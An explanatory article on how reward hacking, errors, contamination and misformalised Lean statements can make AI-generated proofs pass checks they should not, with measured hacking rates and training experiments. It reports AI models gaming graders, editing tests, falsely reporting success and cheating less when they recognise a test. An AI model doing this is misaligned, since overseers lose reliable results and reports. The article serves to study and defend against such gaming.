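# Does reward hacking undermine AI-generated proofs and theoretical ideas? How to tell a discovery from a gamed check

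## What has to be judged, and what a machine check establishes

Reward hacking is scoring well on a check by exploiting a flaw in it, without doing the task the check is meant to measure. A check here is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output, such as a piece of software, another AI model or a human referee. Current AI systems often hack their checks, but they also prove famous theorems. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct.

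The same training teaches a model both to find proofs and to exploit flaws in the checker, because it rewards a passed check however the model passed it. So anyone who reads that an AI has settled an open problem can reasonably ask which it did. The answer depends mostly on the check. Some checks have flaws that a model can easily find, while others are almost impossible to pass without a real proof.

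### Reward hacking in current models

The usual example is a boat race in a video game. An AI that earned points for collecting power-ups learned to speed in circles collecting them and never finished the race. The points were a proxy for racing well, but the AI could earn them without racing well. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that such simple systems find this behaviour more or less by accident. The definition of reward hacking does not require a plan or an intention.

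The process behind it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so the method needs little human labor wherever a program can do the scoring. Programs can score work in coding and mathematics, and reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in both, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

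The training procedure responds only to the score. An attempt that exploits the scoring program earns the same reward as an honest one, so training reinforces whichever occurs. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined how OpenAI's model o3 behaves when human instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. The model favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

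How often models hack depends on the task and on who measures it. Rogero collects several measurements from 2026, which can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The evaluation group METR saw Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempt a hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a test called MirrorCode. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. The research group Transluce estimated that nearly 2% of real coding sessions with users involved flagrant or highly consequential misbehaviour, such as false reports of success.

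The newest figures are lower. In November 2026 the pseudonymous researcher peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested models on honeypots, which are tasks with a tempting shortcut planted in them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Part of the drop may come from the model recognising a test. When peralice added a line to one honeypot's prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

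Findings conflict on whether stronger models hack more. Cursor found that they generally do, while SpecBench found the opposite. For judging discoveries, the difficulty of the task probably matters more. Rogero reports that models which behave well on standard tests may start hacking on harder variants, and may cheat more severely when they get stuck. Models are likely to get stuck on open problems. The conjecture may even be false, in which case no valid proof exists and a model can pass only by exploiting a flaw in the check.

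### What a proof assistant does

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write theorems and proofs as code that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Its main library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

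A complete Lean theorem can be two lines long:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 :=
  by decide
```

The first line names the theorem and, after the colon, gives its formal statement, which is the claim written in Lean's language. The second line is the proof. The word "decide" is a tactic, a command that builds a proof automatically, in this case by computing whether the claim is true. Changing the 2 to a 3 makes the claim false, so the tactic fails and Lean reports an error.

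The tactic produces a proof term, a piece of code that spells out the whole argument. In Lean, a statement is a type, as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel, the small component of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, works through the term and confirms that it has the right type. In his talk *Lean* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, stresses that users have to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation. They don't have to trust an AI either, because the kernel examines only the proof term, whether the AI reached it by insight, by trial and error or by copying.

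This arrangement matters more now that nobody reads the proofs. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal. Users can declare more, but a proof that relies on a false axiom can't be trusted. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* explains that Lean therefore tracks which axioms each proof depends on. A one-line command prints them, and reading that list is an axiom audit.

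The audit also catches missing proofs. Someone who has stated a theorem but not yet proved it can write "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally, with a warning, by using a special axiom that can prove anything. The tutorial site Learn X in Y Minutes states the Collatz conjecture this way. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have worked on it since the 1930s without proving it, but the tutorial's one-line version, which ends in "sorry", compiles. Code that compiles may therefore contain no proof of the theorem it names, and only the warning or the axiom list shows this.

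Even a complete proof with a clean axiom list establishes less than the theorem's name suggests. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they had in mind. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and any exponent n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless, since the kernel won't accept any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement too easy does more damage, because then a proof exists and the kernel accepts it.

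### Four kinds of check

Acceptance by a kernel certifies that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms. The kernel checks every step of the argument, which no other check in use can do. It does not establish what the statement means, or whether a prose proof published next to the code is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the reasoning until the code compiles. The theorem is then proved, if its formal statement is right, but the written proof may still be wrong. Kernels are also software and had a short run of bugs in 2026, though Breitner (2026), who writes proof checkers for Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless somebody asked it to.

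A scoring program runs an output and returns a number or a pass. The result shows how well the output did on the inputs the program tried. Sometimes that is enough, as when an AI claims to have factored a large number. A program can multiply the factors and compare the product with the original, and very little can go wrong. More often the tests cover only a sample of the possible inputs, and a model can fit that sample without solving the general problem. In notes that Rogero quotes, an OpenAI model in training inferred that the tests ran its program on an empty input and checked only the return value, so it chose to report success whenever the input was empty.

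When the check is an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, passing it establishes only that the judge gave a high mark. OpenAI once trained models against a judge that was supposed to reward a nerdy personality, but the judge gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention goblins. There is evidence that AI judges are weak on substance as well as style. Newsroom America reports that in METR's tests of November 2026, models that scored philosophical arguments fell short of human performance.

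Much cruder tricks than a subtle false proof can fool human referees. In another of the early examples in Rogero, a robot claw that had to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it, so that the person watching thought it had succeeded. Referees of mathematics are more careful than that, but they have little time. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. An unfamiliar AI system comes with neither assurance. A good referee's approval does certify that a competent reader followed the argument, found no error and thought the result worth having, which no kernel can judge.

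### Four questions about a claimed discovery

Someone faced with a claimed result has four things to find out:

1. Is the argument valid?
2. Is it an argument for the intended claim?
3. Is the result new?
4. Does it matter?

The questions are in this order because a bad answer to an early one usually makes the later ones unnecessary. They are also independent, so a result can do perfectly on one and fail the next. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena points out that in about 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. That code may still do perfectly on the first question, but a reader who takes it as proof of the main theorem has answered the second incorrectly.

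The kernel settles the first question for formal proofs. It helps with the second only once a person, or a library that people have vetted, has fixed the right statement. It doesn't help with the third, because it accepts a proof from an old textbook as readily as a new one. On the fourth, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, speaking to the Simons Foundation, distinguishes two things a journal considers about a paper, whether it is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean checks only correctness, so it will certify a statement as uninteresting as 17 plus 18 equals 35.

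A theoretical idea without a proof raises the same questions, but the tools for answering them are weaker. There is no formal statement for a kernel to check and often nothing for a scoring program to run, so only AI judges and human readers can assess the idea, and "valid" has to mean that the reasoning supports the conclusion.

### Exploitation, error and contamination

A claimed discovery may collapse because the AI cheated, because it made a mistake that the check missed, or because it repeated an answer from its training data. People tend to say that it cheated, but the three can look the same from outside, because in each case a confident result passed the check and should not have counted. Safeguards against one of these problems do little against another.

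Deliberate exploitation sometimes leaves a record in the model's written reasoning. A benchmark by the researcher Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero cites, found an explicit rationale there in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. Without such a record, intent is hard to establish, and the Lean developers do not try to establish it. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or the system. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious as a precaution, not as a finding about any particular model. This is sensible, because asking a model to behave has worked badly. In a 2025 METR test, the model hacked in 80% of runs under the original prompt, in 80% when the prompt said not to cheat, and in 95% when it asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. The remedy is to repair the check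 or put it where the model cannot tamper with it.

An AI-generated proof can be wrong by accident, without any bad behaviour. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers have since been retracted over a sign error, a kind of mistake human mathematicians also make, and none of the three had Lean code. The remedy is a closer reading or a formal proof, since a proof checker's kernel does not accept a step that fails because of a wrong sign. Error and exploitation are harder to tell apart when a system makes thousands of attempts and submits whatever passes, because the mistakes that survive are the ones the check cannot detect, even if the system never aimed at the check's weak points.

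Contamination is the presence of a problem's solution, or something close to it, in a model's training data. A contaminated proof can be correct and pass every proof checker, but it doesn't support a claim of discovery. The remedy is to search the literature for an existing solution, since a stronger checker would not reveal one. Contamination is different from the lookups that Cursor counted, in which a model fetches an answer from the internet during a test. Those lookups leave a trace in the log, and cutting the model's connection stops them. A model that absorbed the answer in training leaves no such trace and can reproduce the proof offline, possibly presenting it as its own work.

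## Estimating how far a passed check can be trusted

A check with a false acceptance rate of 1% accepts one in every hundred wrong outputs. The probability that a passed output is right can still be below 99%, because it also depends on the share of attempts that were right, which may be very small on an open problem.

### The acceptance formula

Suppose an AI makes many attempts at a problem. Let p be the share of attempts that are genuine solutions, s the share of genuine solutions that the check accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. Of all the attempts, a share p·s is genuine and passes, and a share (1 − p)·f is wrong but passes anyway. Every accepted output belongs to one of these two groups, so the probability that it is genuine is

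p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

The table applies the formula to a million attempts, with a check that accepts every genuine solution (s = 1).

| Genuine share p | False acceptance rate f | Genuine outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Probability that an accepted output is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100,000 | 9,000 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | one in a million | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |

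The top two rows use the same check on problems of different difficulty. On the easier problem a pass is good evidence, while on the harder one the accepted mistakes outnumber the genuine solutions ten to one. The bottom row applies a much stricter check to the harder problem. Its one-in-a-million rate is illustrative and wasn't measured on any real checker.

As a rough guide, a passed check can be trusted only if f is far smaller than p. If the two are equal, an accepted output has about an even chance of being genuine. For that chance to reach 95% when one attempt in a thousand is genuine, f has to be below about one in 19,000. The value of s matters much less. Rejecting half of all genuine solutions lowers the figure in the top row only from 92% to 85%.

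Nobody knows p for an open problem. If the conjecture is false, p is zero and every accepted proof is a false acceptance. So the formula rarely gives an exact figure for a real claim, but it shows how strict the check has to be for a pass to be good evidence for the claim.

Repeated attempts raise the risk that a wrong output passes. If f is 0.1%, the check rejects all of a thousand independent wrong outputs with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one passes about 63% of the time. A company that runs a thousand attempts and announces the one that passed may be announcing a mistake. If f is one in a million, the same thousand outputs produce a false acceptance only about 0.1% of the time. How far a passed check can be trusted therefore depends on the number of attempts as well as on f.

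This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If they repeat the same few mistakes, the risk is lower, because the check tends to accept or reject near-copies together. The risk is higher if the system can see its scores and adjust its attempts.

A second check helps when the wrong outputs it accepts differ from those the first accepts. If two checks each accept 1% of wrong outputs, and do so independently, 0.01% of wrong outputs pass both. That would raise the middle row of the table from 9% to 91%. Two checks that share a flaw, such as the same rounding error, catch little more than one check would.

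### Why the false acceptance rate changes

The formula uses a fixed value for f, the share of wrong outputs that pass, but f varies between systems because they produce different wrong outputs. A check that catches nearly all honest mistakes may miss nearly all the wrong outputs of a model trained against it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a small example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which rewards come from automatic checks. A language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so a model could pass by copying it. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the check rejects. The share of wrong answers that pass,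 f, was therefore 43% (30 of every 70). After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model passed on 99.4% of test prompts but was correct on only 2.2%. With the same check, f had risen to more than 99%.

The researchers planted the shortcut and taught it to the model, so the experiment shows how far f can move but not how often it does.

Their theory explains the movement. Let A be the share of all outputs that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. If the check accepts every correct output, then 1 − q is the result of the acceptance formula, and the share of all outputs that are correct is A·(1 − q). The reward depends only on A. Training pushes A up, while q may rise or fall. Differentiating the product shows that correctness falls exactly when

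A·dq/dt > (1 − q)·dA/dt

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as more outputs pass. For example, if A rises from 50% to 90% while q rises from 20% to 60%, the reward nearly doubles, but the share of correct outputs falls from 40% to 36%.

Moya and colleagues trace the growth of q to two effects. First, hacks contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so the more a model already hacks, the more strongly training reinforces hacking. Second, the growth depends on how similarly the model treats hacks and correct answers. Changes that make correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may also favour hacks over correct answers, or they may do the opposite and reverse the growth of hacking. In simulations of a simpler learner, correctness improved when hacks started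 at 10% of accepted outputs, improved and then declined when they started at 30%, and declined throughout when they started at 50%.

Hacking can rise without showing up in the training record. The record holds the prompts, the outputs and the check's verdicts, and it would look the same if every accepted output were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that a program working only from this record would raise its alarm equally often in either case. The proof does not apply to a person who reads the outputs and knows what the task requires, because that person has information that the check lacks. The researchers used such information to repair the digit task. They audited accepted answers for real correctness and adjusted the training to steer away from the hacks they found. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter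 of them.

### Training against flaws that nobody planted

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a weakness in a common way of checking puzzle answers. The model reads descriptions of several eastbound and westbound trains and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Because a correct rule can take many forms, the check applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and confirms that each gets the right label, rather than comparing the rule with a stored answer. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some models disguised the list as a rule by naming a car from each eastbound train and saying that a train is eastbound if it contains any of those cars.

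The researchers' stricter check renames all the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties, then applies the model's output to this logically equivalent puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails because those names no longer appear in the puzzle.

The study gave 1,000 puzzles to each of a range of models and counted an output as a shortcut if it passed the ordinary check but failed the stricter one. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and over 80 at high, so more reasoning led to more shortcuts. Across all models, about 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the puzzles and nearly 460 from the harder half. This increase with difficulty matters for open problems, which are much harder than any of these puzzles.

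Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning because models trained without it took none. This comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and some models trained with reinforcement learning also took no shortcuts. Comparing two open models is more informative. Olmo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while version 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning under the same setup, took 13.

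Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each. The only difference was that one was rewarded by the ordinary check and the other by the stricter check, which accepts only answers that survive renaming. In the ordinary run, the scores under the two checks rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. In the run rewarded by the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero.

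This evidence comes from one small model on one type of puzzle. The stricter check catches only shortcuts that depend on names, so an overcomplicated rule that happens to fit the given trains would still pass. But the method is useful more widely, because someone designing a check can often list things that should make no difference to a correct answer, change them, and see whether the answer still passes.

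A model won't necessarily find a flaw in a check. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic game where they combined numbers to reach a target. One file held the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another held the test. A model could fill in the blank correctly or edit either file so that the test passed. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the game.

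The researchers then took the models that hadn't learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. Following common practice, they had kept every example that passed the test. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and 1.2% of the kept examples were cheats. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its final test runs, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. So f may depend on details of a model's earlier training that an outsider can't see. Filtering that training data with a flawed check also doesn't remove the examples that exploit the flaw.

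### AlphaEvolve: new constructions and exploits from one search

Search can find a check's weaknesses even when nobody retrains the model. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to rewrite computer programs. A scoring program runs each new version, and the best-scoring versions become the starting point for the next round. When AlphaEvolve is used for mathematics, each version usually searches for the best object it can find, such as an arrangement of points or spheres, within a fixed time (for example, 100 seconds).

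Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 of them, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest. One improvement concerned the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, where the previous best was 592.

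In another problem, the goal is to place as many points as possible on a 64 by 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found 110 points and guessed that 112 were possible, but had failed to find such a set in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the researchers running it suggested near-symmetry and points close to the edge. Such a claim is easy to verify because the coordinates are whole numbers, so a program can compare squared distances exactly for each of the roughly 228,000 triples of points.

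The same system also exploited the checks on other problems. In the first one the researchers attempted, the goal was to find how large a certain integral can be relative to the size of the function in it. A computer usually estimates an integral by sampling the function at finitely many points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited this estimate and earned an impossibly high score. The exploit was easy to spot because mathematicians had already proved an upper limit of 0.411. On a problem with no known limit, an exploit that beat the record only slightly would look just like a discovery.

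*math discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, describes another case. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at equal distance from it. To find a counterexample, AlphaEvolve had to build a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others equidistant from it. Computers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the first scoring program treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points so close together that the program couldn't tell the distances apart. The researchers then divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which penalises bunching. Under the new score, AlphaEvolve managed three equidistant vertices for each vertex, which mathematicians had achieved long before, but never four.

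Tao recommends exact or interval arithmetic for such problems. Exact arithmetic works with whole numbers and fractions and never rounds. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, and carries the range through the calculation. If the entire final range lies above the old record, the true value does too, so rounding cannot have produced the improvement. More generally, the score should be based on the worst case wherever there is uncertainty.

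The researchers applied this principle to a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a series of separate positions. A program that tested only those positions could accept a sofa that cuts through a wall as it moves from one position to the next. The researchers instead counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. The resulting sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the earlier candidates. The proven volume is about 0.03 below the researchers' best estimate of 1.84.

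Such flaws also occur outside arithmetic. In a side experiment, programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it, and the best programs used phrasings that made the model reveal the function.

Later work with AlphaEvolve separates the search from the check more cleanly. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) studied a number called ω. The number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n by n matrices grows roughly as n to the power ω. An earlier theorem turns any set of parameters that satisfies certain constraints into a proof of an upper bound on ω. The researchers used ordinary floating-point arithmetic to search for nearly 7 million parameters, and used AlphaEvolve to improve the search program. They then rounded the parameters to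 fractions and recomputed everything exactly. They also replaced each logarithm with a fraction, rounded in the direction that could not make a failed constraint appear satisfied.

The bound fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the improvement came from the researchers' own optimisation method before they brought in AlphaEvolve. How the parameters were found doesn't affect how far the bound can be trusted. A bug or an exploit in the search program could have wasted the search, but a false bound would have failed the exact calculation.

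The certificate still depends on someone having proved the theorem behind it and correctly translated its constraints into code, and AlphaEvolve does neither. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three further problems, leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics and to get from examples to a general theorem.

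### Can training only make likely proofs likelier?

Some researchers also suspect that training a model on passed checks merely raises the probability of answers that the original model already gave fairly often, an effect called distribution sharpening. If that is all the training does, a strict check can keep out false proofs, but the trained model will never find a proof that the original would not have found with enough attempts.

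In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) tested this with Lean proofs. They trained an open theorem-proving model with GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. On 200 theorems held out of training, the trained model outperformed the original when each had up to 16 attempts per theorem. As the number of attempts grew towards 512, the trained model's advantage shrank and it fell behind.

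As with repeated false acceptances, if a model proves a theorem with probability r per attempt, it succeeds at least once in N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. Suppose training raises every r by a fifth. For a theorem with r = 1/2, success on a single attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but 512 attempts were already almost certain to succeed. For a theorem with r = 1/512, a single attempt still almost always fails, but success over 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. Gains over many attempts therefore have to come from making rare proofs more likely. He et al. found that GRPO almost never did this for the rarest correct proofs.

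They then cut the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if the model already gave it a high probability, and had the algorithm take two passes over each batch of attempts. With these changes, training tended to reinforce rare proofs instead. During one run through 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the modified version 8,065. The sharpening here therefore came largely from the algorithm and was not an inevitable result of rewarding passes. However, the researchers had picked most of these theorems because an earlier search that used a great deal of compute had proved them, so the experiment can't show whether training reaches proofs that are out of range for the original model.

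The debate was still open in late 2026. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) restates the sharpening view, in which training narrows the original model's wide variety of answers, some of them wrong, to a few. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared training that only sharpens with training that rewards correct answers. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, sharpening alone brought limited gains on mathematics problems, while rewarding correct answers brought robust gains. This is evidence that the reward adds something, though results from models this small are weak evidence about the largest systems. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), a modest amount of training towards a sharper distribution increased the share of problems solved within several attempts, so even sharpening need not narrow what a model can do.

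When sharpening occurs, it affects hacks as well as proofs. In the Countdown-Code experiment, most of the models showed no cheating that reinforcement learning could amplify until a few cheats got into their training examples.

A sound check, meaning one that accepts only correct outputs, doesn't limit how novel those outputs can be. Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof whether the model had a one-in-two or a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it. Any limit on novelty comes from the system that produces the attempts.

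Saying that a proof was "already in" the original model also means little, because a language model assigns some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, including proofs that nobody has found. What matters in practice is whether the proof turns up within the number of attempts someone can run. If training raises the chance of finding it from one in a billion to one in a thousand, a hopeless search becomes feasible, even though the original model could in principle have produced the same proof.

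Search gets around the limit in another way, because each round starts from the best result so far rather than the model's first guess. Tao is confident that the AlphaEvolve constructions that beat the best published results did not come from the model's training data. But Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best where the right combination of standard ideas existed and nobody had spent the time to find it. They doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need a really new insight.

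## Checking that the theorem proved is the theorem meant

A valid Lean proof can still be a false acceptance if its formal statement differs in meaning from the original problem. Such a statement is called a misformalisation.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a repository of the same name, where Google DeepMind and outside contributors have collected 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. The contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations so far. In 87%, the original problem was clear and the mistake arose in translation into Lean, for example through a misplaced bracket. In 8%, the original left out a condition that experts take for granted, for example that a claim need only hold for large numbers. In the remaining 5%, the source was wrong, usually because of a typo.

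### Why the kernel cannot detect a wrong statement

Lean's kernel does not take the original English problem as input. Many Lean files include the English version as a comment, but Lean ignores comments when it checks a proof. It also ignores the meaning of names, so a theorem named "riemann_hypothesis" could state that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) breaks the route from a problem to a reported result into steps. Someone states the problem, a person or an AI translates it into Lean, a prover writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and someone reports the outcome. The kernel guarantees only that the proof is valid for the Lean statement. If that statement mistranslates the problem, a better kernel would not help, since there is nothing wrong with the proof.

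A misformalisation can make a problem easier or make it impossible. Even an impossible one can mislead, because many open questions have a yes-or-no answer, and a system that fails to prove a statement may prove its negation. For example, if a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem mistakenly allows zero, an AI could submit a valid disproof of that version and appear to have refuted the theorem itself.

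### Three small errors in Lean

Each of the next three theorems has a complete proof that Lean accepts. The first has contradictory hypotheses:

```
theorem below_and_above (x : Int) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : x = 17 := by
  omega
```

The brackets introduce a whole number x and two hypotheses, that x is below zero and that x is above zero. The claim is that x equals 17. No number satisfies both hypotheses, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. The tactic "omega", which handles simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction and completes the proof. It would also prove that x equals 18. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous because it is true but applies to nothing.

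Contradictions in real problems are harder to spot. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe one from an early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. The olympiad problem concerns an endlessly repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number smaller than N be a period. But zero is smaller than N, and it counts as a period of every sequence because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the requirement, so a model could prove the problem in a few lines without any combinatorics. The correct version considers only periods greater than zero.

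The second error involves subtraction:

```
theorem truncated : (2 : Nat) - 3 = 0 := by
  decide
```

Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, and every function in Lean must return some value, so subtraction stops at zero. For similar reasons, dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative number gives zero. These conventions are convenient for writing proofs, but they can change what a statement means. In one of the audit's examples, a quantity P on day t is t² − 12t + 180, and the task is to find on which of the first six days P equals 160. The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean's natural numbers, 4 − 24 is 0, so P is 180 on day 2 and the right answer becomes unprovable. The same convention can also make a claim easier to prove. For example, the claim that a − b is never negative is false for ordinary numbers but true for Lean's natural numbers.

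The third error is a missing condition:

```
theorem has_prime_factor : ∃ p : Nat, p ∣ 91 := by
  exact ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The statement should be that some prime number p divides 91, but it doesn't require p to be prime. The proof therefore uses 1, which divides every integer, instead of 7 or 13. A textbook exercise in the audit has the same flaw. The exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. In the Lean version, p can be any natural number, and p = 1 gives the subgroup with a single element, which is always normal.

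A statement can also leave out part of the question. A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. Widely used Lean versions contain only the inequality. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar omission in the Lean version of a 1962 olympiad problem that asks which numbers satisfy an inequality. That version requires a proof that every solution lies in a certain range, but not that every number in that range is a solution.

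That Lean version also contains the range, which contestants had to find. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial hint, because finding the answer is often harder than proving it. The answer can be left blank instead, but a system can exploit the blank too. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of an equation with 1/2 × 2 on one side and a blank on the other. If a system fills in zero as a natural number, Lean interprets the whole equation in natural numbers, where 1/2 rounds down to 0, and accepts it. Declaring in advance that the answer is a fraction prevents this. Other bad answers are harder to exclude. A system asked for the smallest number with some property could enter "the smallest number with this property" and prove that it is correct. A person has to judge whether such an answer is informative.

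### How common these errors are

The June 2026 audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues covers five widely used collections of Lean problems. Other researchers have copied and altered these collections, so the audit examined 13 variants, containing 10,318 statements in total. The auditors wrote programs that search for typical mistakes. For example, when a program finds a subtraction a − b in natural numbers, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and flags the subtraction if it can't.

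The programs reported 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, and some are false alarms, because the programs can miss an existing guarantee. The auditors mechanically confirmed a defect in 398 of them (one sentence in the paper gives 399), for example by finding specific numbers that disprove the statement or by proving that its hypotheses contradict each other. Half of the 398 are axioms in one collection, ProverBench, and a prover could cite these axioms instead of proving anything. None of these totals is an error rate, because a faulty statement is counted again in every variant that contains it.

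Correcting the statements raised some of the provers' scores and lowered others. The auditors chose 20 statements that were unprovable as written, on which two AI provers had scored zero. After the auditors corrected them, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate exercises, many errors had made statements too easy, and the provers scored lower on a corrected version. Both kinds of error can occur in one collection, and their effects on the overall score can partly cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that the statements are correct.

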